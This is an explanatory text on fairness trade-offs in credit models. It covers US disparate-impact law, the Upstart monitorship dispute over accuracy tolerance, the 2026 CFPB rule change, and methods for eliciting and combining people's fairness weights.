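In the United States, an applicant who wants an outside body to overturn the weight a lender has chosen must rely mainly on anti-discrimination law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all consumer and business credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. Neither statute specifies how much profit or accuracy a lender must give up to lend more evenly. But for decades regulators read both statutes as containing a test that implied an amount. In 2026 the agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act withdrew that test.

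### Why race cannot have a weight

Both statutes prohibit disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the protected traits include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. With narrow exceptions, a lender may not use any of them as a variable in a credit model. It therefore cannot set one threshold for Black applicants and another for white applicants, as some policies that Liu and colleagues simulated would. A $50 bonus for each loan to a Black borrower would be illegal for the same reason, even if it cost almost nothing and helped everyone who received a loan.

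The ban also covers close proxies, which are variables that help the model solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. Correlation alone does not make a variable a close proxy. For example, people who have held a credit account for 30 years are usually older, but a long record may also be evidence of how they handle debt. Lenders often reduce the risk that such variables act as proxies by capping them, so that an account open for 30 years counts the same as one open for ten.

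On race itself, then, the law imposes a constraint, which not even a gain in diversity can override.

### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that fall harder on a protected group. A court or regulator examining a lending model asks first whether the model disadvantages the group disproportionately, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, and finally whether an alternative with a smaller disparity would also serve that need. In the regulators' official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the last step depended on whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

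Those five words did not specify how large a loss of profit rules out an alternative. Suppose a lender's model earns $100,000 and approves Black applicants at 84% of the rate for white applicants. One alternative earns $99,000 and raises that figure to 88%, and another earns $96,000 and raises it to 93%. If any loss of profit rules out an alternative, the lender can keep its model. A court that tolerated a 2% loss would require the first alternative, and one that tolerated 5% could require the second.

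The tolerance limits how much the lender must give up in total, not how much it must give up per loan. If the first alternative makes 40 more loans to Black applicants, the lender gives up $25 for each, but a 2% tolerance would also require it to give up $1,000 for only ten more loans, or $100 each. So the test implies a λ in each case but doesn't set one for all cases.

Judges and regulators have described the tolerance differently. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", and one federal court took that to mean comparable rather than identical. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected the phrase in 2013 and required only that the alternative serve the lender's interests. But the law firm Relman Colfax found in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) that neither courts nor agencies had set a concrete threshold.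 Some lenders set their own. For instance, a lender that would not rebuild a model after its performance slipped by 5% might accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public attempt to set the tolerance concerned Upstart, a company whose machine-learning models approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. The models use unusual information, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that Relman Colfax would test Upstart's model as an independent monitor and publish the results.

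Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

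The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining variables. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, as measured by the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.86.

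The monitor looked for alternatives when a ratio was below 0.90 and unlikely to be due to chance. This threshold was stricter than the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.80, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for employment. A ratio below 0.90 was not a violation, and the monitor noted that credit models often show such a disparity for at least one group.

Upstart adopted the 0.90 trigger and developed a new method of searching for fairer models, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back so that the first can reduce them. But to limit its costs, Upstart planned to use this method against approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. For a group at 0.86, it would use an older kind of search. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax recommended using the new method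 whenever the ratio was below 0.90, if Upstart found that the method worked.

The monitor then looked for alternatives by trying different combinations of variables and settings. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or failed ordinary reliability checks. Upstart accepted those conditions but disagreed with the monitor about the remaining one, that an alternative must not perform "meaningfully worse" than the existing model.

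### Two tests of the same model

Upstart judges its models by a confidential error measure that covers both defaults and early repayments, which cost investors interest. A lower score is better. To estimate the score, Upstart divides its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one part and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the results.

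The average would vary with the data. Using five parts, the monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points, so a fresh average would fall within 10 points of the first about 68% of the time. It proposed that Upstart adopt a fairer model if its average error was no more than 10 points worse. A 95% range would have allowed 20 points, but the monitor chose the narrower range because it was easier to defend.

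Upstart tests both models on the same parts of the data, takes the difference, and repeats this at least 15 times. It then checks whether the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. The following invented figures, with only five comparisons, show how the tests can disagree.

| Part left out | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 970 | 973 | 3 |
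| Second | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| Third | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| Fifth | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor's range runs from 990 to 1,010. The alternative's average falls within that range, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. It fails Upstart's test because it did worse on every part. The average difference is 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

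The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted the range by using the existing model. Upstart knew that the model's error might be 1,005, so it could hardly say that an alternative with a likely error of 1,005 would fail to meet its needs. The monitor compared this to employment cases in which courts let employers treat test scores within a band as equal. It added that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Upstart itself usually replaces a model only when the new one is at least one point better.

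Upstart answered that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. A traditional bank might tolerate some loss of accuracy, but Upstart's business depends on giving the best predictions it can to other lenders and investors, who could take their money elsewhere.

Upstart seems right about the narrower statistical question. Some parts of the data are harder for any model to predict, and comparing the models part by part removes that shared difficulty. A company that accepts some uncertainty around an average of 1,000 has not agreed to accept the same uncertainty around a worse average. But Upstart's test shows only that a difference exists, and the company still has to judge whether 4.8 points matters.

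The monitor's range does not settle that either, because its width depends on how much testing has been done. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of five would shrink the range to about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow. The range would shrink even though nothing about the borrowers or the business had changed. With enough data, both tests would reject almost any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. A tolerance stated in dollars or as a share of profit would not shrink with more testing or data.

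### What the alternatives would have cost

The monitor did estimate the effects on lending and profit for two alternatives, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

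Both models improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group tested. But only Model 2 was within the 10-point range. It cost about 1% of profit for each 1% increase in loans. Moving from Model 2 to Model 4 would have cost about 1.3% of profit for each further 1% increase.

These profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which tends to make an alternative that disagrees with it look worse. The monitor had reason to doubt that assumption, since all three models overestimated defaults on a set of older loans. Model 2 also predicted defaults about as well as the existing model did. Model 4 was harder to judge, because it would have refused fewer people who would repay but approved more who would default.

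In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simpler baseline model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it outperformed the baseline on two of the five parts of that later data. This suggests a small difference measured in development may mostly disappear once the model is in use. The evidence is limited because the monitor had used information from later loans to decide which variables the fairer model should leave out.

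Upstart chooses the model, but its partners would have borne most of the loss. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so either alternative would have increased its direct income. The error measure cannot show whether those partners would accept 3.6% less expected profit, but Upstart could have asked them.

The monitor never formally recommended Model 2, because Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was complete. It asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations but refused to use the 10-point range, or a similar one, as a basis for accepting alternatives. The monitor recorded an impasse in its final report, published on 27 March 2024.

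Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. But it warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if it had to match the old one's performance exactly, because developers have tuned the old one to do as well as possible on the chosen measure. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified. The monitorship rested on a private agreement, so no judge ruled on the dispute.

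### The 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed a change to them that November and issued the final version, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the following April. It took effect on 21 July. The old regulation referred to an "effects test" that Congress had intended to apply to credit, but the new one states that the Act does not provide for one.

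This does more than free lenders from having to give up any accuracy. Suppose a lender finds a model that is as accurate as its own but refuses fewer reliable Black applicants, which researchers who study equally accurate models say is often possible. Under the old test, the lender could be liable for ignoring that model. On the CFPB's reading, the lender may ignore it, or even a more accurate one, unless the lender intends to discriminate.

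The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and it gave great weight to a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to results and not motives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits. According to the CFPB, earlier regulators relied solely on the legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices".

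The CFPB also argued that disparate-impact liability could defeat the Act's purpose. A lender worried about its approval ratios might take race into account when designing its policies, or drop a useful new product because it could not predict how different groups would fare.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact, in a 1971 employment case. They also noted that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the provision could refer to degrees of intent.

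The critics' best argument seems to be the comparison with another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one on home loans. That section has no phrase about results either, and its wording resembles that of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answered that the home-loan section comes with an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit statute has no such exemption. That difference is real, but Congress added the exemption well after it passed the section, so the exemption is a weak reason to read the two statutes in opposite ways.

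Critics also argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. A developer may not know that a variable works against one group, and the old test could address that harm without evidence of motive. The CFPB replied that policy concerns cannot override the statute.

Courts have the final word on what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have held that the Act does and two more that have assumed so, but it thinks none of them analysed the text properly. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim, but would have to persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's reading.

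The National Fair Housing Alliance is also asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the plaintiffs allege that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is among the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

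Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act, announced in August 2026 that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims "in any context". The FTC said it had exceeded its powers by bringing such claims in the past. It will still pursue disparate-treatment claims. It also reviewed its old settlements and loosened or otherwise changed three companies' obligations, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

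### Special purpose credit programmes

Until 2026, a lender could lawfully favour borrowers of a particular race only through a special purpose credit programme, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act exempts from its ban on discrimination. A commercial lender needed a written plan showing that the people it meant to help would probably be denied credit under its usual standards or get it on worse terms. It could then limit the programme to people who shared a trait such as race or sex. Within such a programme, a separate threshold for Black applicants could be legal.

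Upstart proposed a programme of this kind during the monitorship. It would have offered lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by their census tract, and each partner lender could have chosen whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it but took no position on its merits.

The new rule bars commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join their credit programmes. They may still use other protected traits, such as age, but must have evidence for each participant that the trait would have kept that person from getting credit without the programme. NCLC expects these requirements to end commercial programmes in practice. The requirements for non-profit programmes and those authorised by law have not changed.

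In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to set up such programmes. The FDIC (2026) said the withdrawal was needed to stop lenders from relying on the statement to discriminate.

### Where disparate impact still applies

Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still stands. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot overturn the Court's interpretation of the statute. Federal law may therefore require a lender to look for a less discriminatory model when it lends against a house, but not when it makes an unsecured personal loan to the same customer.

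State law covers some of what federal law does not. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. State courts do not have to follow the CFPB when interpreting state statutes. A national lender may find it simpler to keep testing all its models than to run one system for New York and another for states with weaker laws. Some industry groups told the CFPB that they expected to continue testing.

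A lender that tests for disparities has to estimate applicants' race. If it then picks Model 2 because that model approves more Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could say that race influenced the choice. The model would not use race, and every applicant would face the same formula. Even so, industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate the make-up of their applicant pools.

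### Why area income may still be usable

The $50 bonus in the running example depends on where applicants live, not on their race. Neither federal statute lists neighbourhood income as a protected trait. A lender could therefore set a lower threshold in lower-income areas, as in the Philadelphia Fed study, under a policy that does not on its face treat applicants differently because of race.

But the lender's reason for choosing area income matters. Under the commentary to the new rule, neutral criteria still break the law if they act as proxies for protected traits and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. Because the wording includes "advantaging", a lender that uses such a proxy to help a protected group also breaks the law.

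Suppose two lenders offer the same $50 bonus in the same neighbourhoods. The first chose every area with a median income below 80% of the metropolitan median, because few banks lend there. The second tried several income limits and chose 80% because it brought in the most Black borrowers. The first lender has a good defence, but the second lender's records of how it chose the limit are evidence against it, even though the two lenders' thresholds, losses and customers could be identical.

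The first lender can also point to commercial reasons and to the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that may require banks to serve communities that lack credit. It should still record its reasons before it looks at the racial effects, and check how closely its definition of an area tracks race. An income limit that applies across a whole region is easier to defend than a hand-picked list of neighbourhoods. Even with these precautions, a court could reject the bonus, and a state law could prohibit it even if federal law allows it.

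The law therefore makes it risky to state some weights openly. A lender can publish its λ if it says the aim is access for poor neighbourhoods, so a lender whose actual aim is racial equity has a reason to describe the same λ as a policy on income. Readers then can't tell from the published λ what the lender values.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A company that supplies such a system must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and state how accurate the system is. The company may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, whereas Upstart's monitor had to work from estimates of race.

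These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 under the Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act has no equivalent of the 0.90 ratio or the 10-point range, so a European lender that finds a fairer but slightly less accurate model must still decide how much accuracy to give up.

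## How people are asked for their weights

A lender that is legally free to choose a bonus may want to know what the public, or its own applicants, would choose. Hardly anyone could answer "What should λ be?", so researchers usually ask something easier and work out the weight from the answer. They have asked people to compare outcomes, pick a policy from a range, judge pairs of individuals, or set limits on disparity. Some researchers do ask for the weights directly.

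### Two answers that bracket a weight

Suppose a lender asks a member of the public about two packages of extra loans to under-served areas. The first has 200 loans to people whose chances of repaying average 0.875. The second has those loans plus another 200 to people further down the list, whose chances average 0.825.

| | First 200 loans | Next 200 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 175 | 165 |
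| Borrowers who default | 25 | 35 |
| Cost to the lender | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost per loan | $25 | $75 |

She would make the first 200 loans but not the next 200. Her first answer implies that an extra loan is worth at least $25 to her, and her second that it is worth at most $75, so her λ is between the two. A lender that adopted her view would set its threshold for under-served areas between 0.875 and 0.825. If it then asked her about a package that cost $50 a loan, either answer would halve the range. Three more such questions would leave a range about $3 wide.

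Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest a similar method for policymakers, who would see a series of comparisons from their own field. The analyst would then pick the λ that best fits their answers. This is safer than halving the range each time, because people make mistakes. If the woman in the example had misread the first question and said no, every later question would have been about amounts below $25, and she could never have said that $50 was acceptable.

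The calculation also assumes that she was weighing loans against the lender's money. She may instead have refused the second package because it leaves 35 people with debts they cannot pay. The lender could check by offering her the same package with a charity covering the $15,000. If she still refused, the lender could not use her refusal to estimate how much profit she would give up for wider lending.

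### Picking a policy from a range

Showing someone several policies at once is quicker than asking about pairs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did this in a survey of 136 Americans, whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity matched the census. Respondents chose how to divide free rides to court in an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents. Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. A graphic showed the options, including one that got the most people to court and another that gave each group half the rides.

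The vast majority of respondents were willing to keep fewer people out of jail overall to give more rides to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both chose to give Black clients about 50% of the rides, although Democrats more often chose more than half. Opinions varied widely within each party, and the patterns were similar by gender and race. With only 136 respondents, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference between the parties. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say the support for equity matches an earlier result by Koenecke and colleagues, who studied advertising for food assistance.

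An average of 50% may partly reflect how natural an even split looks. The effect of an even split also depends on whether people are dividing rides or money. Suppose Black clients live eight miles from the courthouse, white clients live two miles away, and a ride costs $5 a mile. An equal number of rides then gives Black clients 80% of the money, while equal spending gives them only 20% of the rides. The researchers asked about rides because that was easier to explain, but their main model penalises gaps in spending. Someone who chose "half" for rides might have chosen it for money too, and the resulting policy would have been very different.

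*Designing Interfaces to Help Stakeholders Comprehend, Navigate, and Manage Algorithmic Trade-Offs* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that let people explore trade-offs in predicting, from COMPAS records, whether defendants would reoffend. One control moved the threshold, trading off false positives against false negatives. Another showed a frontier between total errors and the disparity between two groups, and users could click on any point. Disparity was the difference between the groups in the number of false positives or of false negatives, whichever was larger. Cutting the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three more errors for each reduction of one in the disparity.

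In a randomised test, some participants saw the results as coloured dots, some read them as text, and some had no tool. Everyone then answered six factual questions, two of them about tradeoffs.

| | No tool | Dots | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 93 | 86 |
| Correct answers on basic concepts | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Correct answers on tradeoffs | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

The tool clearly helped, but even people who read the text version got about a third of the tradeoff questions wrong. They may not have known it, because the three groups rated their own understanding about equally. People with the tool also rated it above 5.5 out of 7 for helping them find a model that represented their values. Some of them probably chose a tradeoff they had misunderstood, so a survey should test comprehension and not just ask people whether they understood.

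Participants differed widely in the models they chose. About 22% chose the smallest possible disparity and 17% the fewest errors, with the rest in between. When they traded one kind of error against the other, 29% picked the middle setting, which gave the fewest errors overall. These may be sincere views, but the ends and middle of a scale are also the easiest places for someone unsure to stop.

### Judging pairs of people

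Someone with no view about policies may still have a firm view about whether two particular people deserve the same treatment. The method of Jung and colleagues starts from judgments of this kind. In a lending version, a respondent would read two applicants' files and choose one of four answers:

- the lender must treat them alike
- the first must do at least as well as the second
- the second must do at least as well as the first
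- the lender may treat them differently

Software then looks for the most accurate model that follows the answers. The model's decisions can involve chance, so treating two people alike means giving them the same probability of approval. One setting limits how far those probabilities may differ. If the limit is 10 percentage points and the model approves one applicant 80% of the time and the other 50% of the time, the gap exceeds the limit by 20 points. A second setting caps the average excess across all pairs, so the model can violate a few requirements that would greatly reduce its accuracy while meeting the rest.

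Suppose one applicant has a 93% chance of repaying and another has an 87% chance, and the respondent wants them treated alike. With a threshold of 0.90, the lender would approve only the first. To treat them alike, it could approve both and expect to lose $30 on the second, or refuse both and give up an expected $30 on the first. The respondent has not said which, because Jung and colleagues deliberately ask only how people should fare relative to each other. A respondent who wanted equal treatment out of sympathy for the second applicant could therefore cause the first to be refused a loan.

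The researchers tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two should receive equal treatment. The students knew each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant later reoffended. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a student who thought the police target minorities could discount a Black defendant's record.

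Some students' answers allowed large gains in fairness, by their own standard, for a slight loss of accuracy. Others' answers were so strict that the software could do little better than mix its most accurate model with random guesses. More requirements generally led to more errors, but the number of requirements explained only part of the variation. Among students with about 16 requirements each, the error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points, compared with a full range of 32% with no requirements to 50% at worst.

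The students were not affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change it. A more general difficulty is that judging pairs does not show people how their answers would affect accuracy. A student who asked for equal treatment could not see how many wrong predictions it would cause.

### Setting a limit on disparity

Experts often state fairness as a limit, such as a gap of no more than 10 percentage points between two groups. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) studied what limits people without AI expertise would set for a credit-rating model. They recruited 30 people through social media and university channels and analysed the answers of 26, leaving out four who thought fairness depended on which facts the model used rather than on how its results differed between people.

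Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher, using a prototype tool with the German credit records. They chose which traits the model should not discriminate on and ranked them. For each trait, they picked a measure of fairness, or described their own, and set the most unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could change their ranking.

Participants chose about six traits each, most often gender, age and foreign-worker status. Experts who use these records typically check only those three. But 15 participants also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependants. One participant said of the telephone, "I think that's just nonsense." An exercise that asked people to weigh profit against equality between men and women would not have covered much of what bothered this group.

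They also disagreed with experts about how to measure fairness. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which means that a person would get the same result if only one trait were different. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different traits. That makes their views hard to express as a single λ, since someone might want equal error rates for foreign workers and no effect from owning a telephone.

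Participants set strict limits, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equal error rates for foreign workers, whereas experts commonly accept 10% or 20%. For measures that participants put together themselves, the limits ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

These answers are weak evidence that the public wants lenders to be much fairer than experts do. The researchers asked, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?", but not what participants would give up to achieve it, and the tool did not show how a stricter limit would affect defaults, profits or approvals. Few people would choose more unfairness if they saw no drawback to less. Luo and colleagues report that some participants first asked for perfect fairness, then relaxed the limit once they considered what was practical, which suggests that seeing these effects could have moved them further. The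 percentages also mean different things for different measures, so a limit of 3% on one is not necessarily stricter than 5% on another.

The study is better evidence about which traits and measures people care about than about how much they care. Its evidence on both is limited because the sample was small, mostly young and highly educated, and more than half of those recruited had never applied for a loan.

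### Assigning weights directly

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, published in December 2025, would have stakeholders put numbers on their goals. The framework includes eight measures of fairness, which come from combining three choices. A measure can compare individuals or groups. It can accept existing differences in merit or treat them as a product of injustice. And it can cover everyone or only the people who truly qualify. Training then minimises

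prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

where each R is a ratio that equals 1 at perfect parity, each w is the weight on that measure, and λ sets how much fairness matters compared with accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues tested the framework with imaginary groups, such as public safety advocates and civil rights organisations, and assigned their preferences on the basis of published literature. They left studies with real users for later. Their simulations on the COMPAS data show a tradeoff such users would face, between consistent treatment of similar individuals, which the public safety advocates preferred, and parity between racial groups, which the civil rights organisations preferred.

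| Weights (individuals, groups) | Consistency between individuals | Parity between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Consistency is only 0.08 higher with 90% of the weight than with 10%, although an advocate who gave it 90% might expect nearly full consistency. In some cases, including the COMPAS data, moving the last of the weight onto group parity made both measures worse. Nobody could predict these effects from the weights alone, so people who assign weights need to see the results and have a chance to revise their choices. The exact figures may not carry over to other models. Accuracy above 90% is surprisingly high for these records, on which Yu and colleagues reached about 72%.

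Other tools have users weight the facts about an applicant. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, describe a prototype that showed people why a model had made a loan decision and let them change how much each fact counted. Lowering the weight on having a telephone differs from raising the weight on diversity, and it may not widen lending. People's assessments in that project also varied with their national culture, so a bank operating in several countries should not assume that answers from one apply in another.

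### How far to trust the answers

A stable preference should stay the same when the question changes slightly. The simplest test of stability would be to ask the same people to make the same tradeoff on two separate days, but none of the studies described here did this, so the evidence on stability is indirect.

People may favour whichever option they see first. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues guarded against this by randomly showing each respondent the options in ascending or descending order. If every answer shifted five percentage points towards the end the respondent saw first, the errors would cancel out in the average, but each answer would still be five points off. Respondents would also look more divided than they were, so part of the wide spread within each party could have come from the order of the options.

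In the study by Luo and colleagues, ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during a single session. Most of the changes were small, such as moving one trait up or down within the top three. The researchers had just told them that measures of fairness can conflict and invited them to reconsider, so the changes could reflect learning, a wish to cooperate, or weak initial preferences.

Yu and colleagues asked people twice how much they trusted the algorithm. Among those who used the tool in between, 47% changed their answer, and slightly more of them lost trust than gained it. But 30% of the group that only worked through the factual questions also changed their answer. Trust is not a weight, but if half an hour of thinking about a subject can change how much people trust an algorithm, it may well change the weights they choose too.

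A person's own stake also affects their answers. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that people find a system fairer when it has decided in their favour, so they did not tell participants how the model would have rated them. A lender that surveys its own customers and rejected applicants cannot do the same, because these people already know its decision. It should at least report the two groups' answers separately.

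People sometimes change their answers for good reason. Someone who relaxes a limit after learning that it would double the number of defaults has given a better answer the second time. But if an answer changes with the order of the options, the respondent may have no settled view. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could repeat one question later in the session without adding any information, and repeat another after explaining the consequences. The researcher could also ask a question with a clearly better answer, such as whether to make 200 loans or 190 for the same $5,000, because a respondent who picks 190 has probably misunderstood the task.

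People can give consistent answers without having considered the question carefully. A respondent may choose a 50% share in a few minutes without hearing from a defendant who went to jail because they had no ride. Wong objects that polls don't require anyone to respond to other people's reasons, and the same objection applies here.

### What respondents should see

A question about limits is much more informative when it states the consequences. Suppose 2,000 people apply from under-served areas and the lender approves 300, or 15%, compared with 31% elsewhere. Suppose also that the lender closes the gap only by lending to more people in under-served areas. As in the running example, there are about 40 applicants at each percentage point of risk just below the threshold, and we assume the same number at each point further down.

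| Largest gap allowed | Extra loans | Repaid | Defaults | Cost to lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 10 points | 120 | 106 | 14 | $1,800 |
| 6 points | 200 | 175 | 25 | $5,000 |
| 3 points | 260 | 226 | 34 | $8,450 |
| 0 points | 320 | 275 | 45 | $12,800 |

A respondent who would have chosen a limit of 3 points without the table can now see that going from 6 points to 3 brings 60 more loans for $3,450, or $57.50 each. Going from 3 points to complete equality costs $72.50 per additional loan. If she still chooses 3, she places her λ between $57.50 and $72.50, much as she would by answering the pairwise questions, and accepts nine more defaults than a limit of 6 points would cause.

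The respondent should also know who bears the losses. She may accept the $8,450 loss readily if the lender's investors absorb it, but choose differently if 1,000 existing customers each pay $8.45 more, especially if she is one of them. The defaults harm the new borrowers themselves, and she would learn more from a short account of what happens after a default than from the number 34. She should also know that these figures are estimates, and that a modest error could triple the $5,000 cost in the third row.

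All this takes time and attention. Nine of the participants in the credit-rating study said that the measures took considerable effort to understand, even with a researcher beside them. Of the six experts Yu and colleagues interviewed, one wanted the tool to include five more ways of comparing groups, and another warned that each addition would make it less intuitive. The format matters too. People over 34 gained more from the text version than younger people did, and there were signs that the dots worked better for graduates. A lender surveying hundreds of people could offer both formats, show four or five policies instead of a whole frontier, and check whether those who failed the comprehension questions chose differently from the rest.

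## How conflicting answers are combined, and what public bodies have done

A lender that asks a hundred people for their weights may get a different number from each, but it can run only one lending policy, so someone has to combine the answers into a single λ. The method they choose affects the result.

### Mean, median and the incentive to exaggerate

Suppose five people advise the lender on its bonus for loans to under-served areas.

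| Adviser | Bonus they want |
|---|---|
| Investor | $0 |
| Branch manager | $20 |
| Existing customer | $30 |
| Debt adviser | $50 |
| Community organiser | $100 |

The mean is $40 and the median, or middle answer, is $30. In the running example, a $40 bonus sets the threshold at 0.86 and a $30 bonus sets it at 0.87. About 40 applicants fall between these thresholds, and they get loans only if the mean is used.

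If the lender uses the mean, the organiser can raise it to exactly the $100 she wants by exaggerating and asking for $400. The investor can bring it back to zero by answering −$500, and then neither answer reflects what the person thinks a loan is worth. Under the median, the organiser gains nothing by asking for $400, because her honest answer is already above the middle one. An answer below $30 could only move the result further from what she wants. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, start from the median partly for this reason.

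The median also has weaknesses. It ignores how strongly people feel, so if three advisers wanted no bonus and two wanted $100, the result would be zero. People can also shift it by voting more than once. If the organiser answers an online survey under two extra names, the median rises from $30 to $50. A lender could get the same result without anyone cheating by inviting two more organisers onto the panel, so whoever chooses the panel has a lot of influence over the weight.

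### Exchange rates that contradict one another

Conitzer, Brill and Freeman want society to agree on numerical tradeoffs between different harms, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as burning a gallon of gasoline. Taking the median of voters' answers works well for two harms, but their example shows that with three, the medians can contradict each other even when each voter's answers are consistent.

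| | An acre of forest, in gallons of gasoline | A gallon of gasoline, in bags of trash | An acre of forest, in bags of trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

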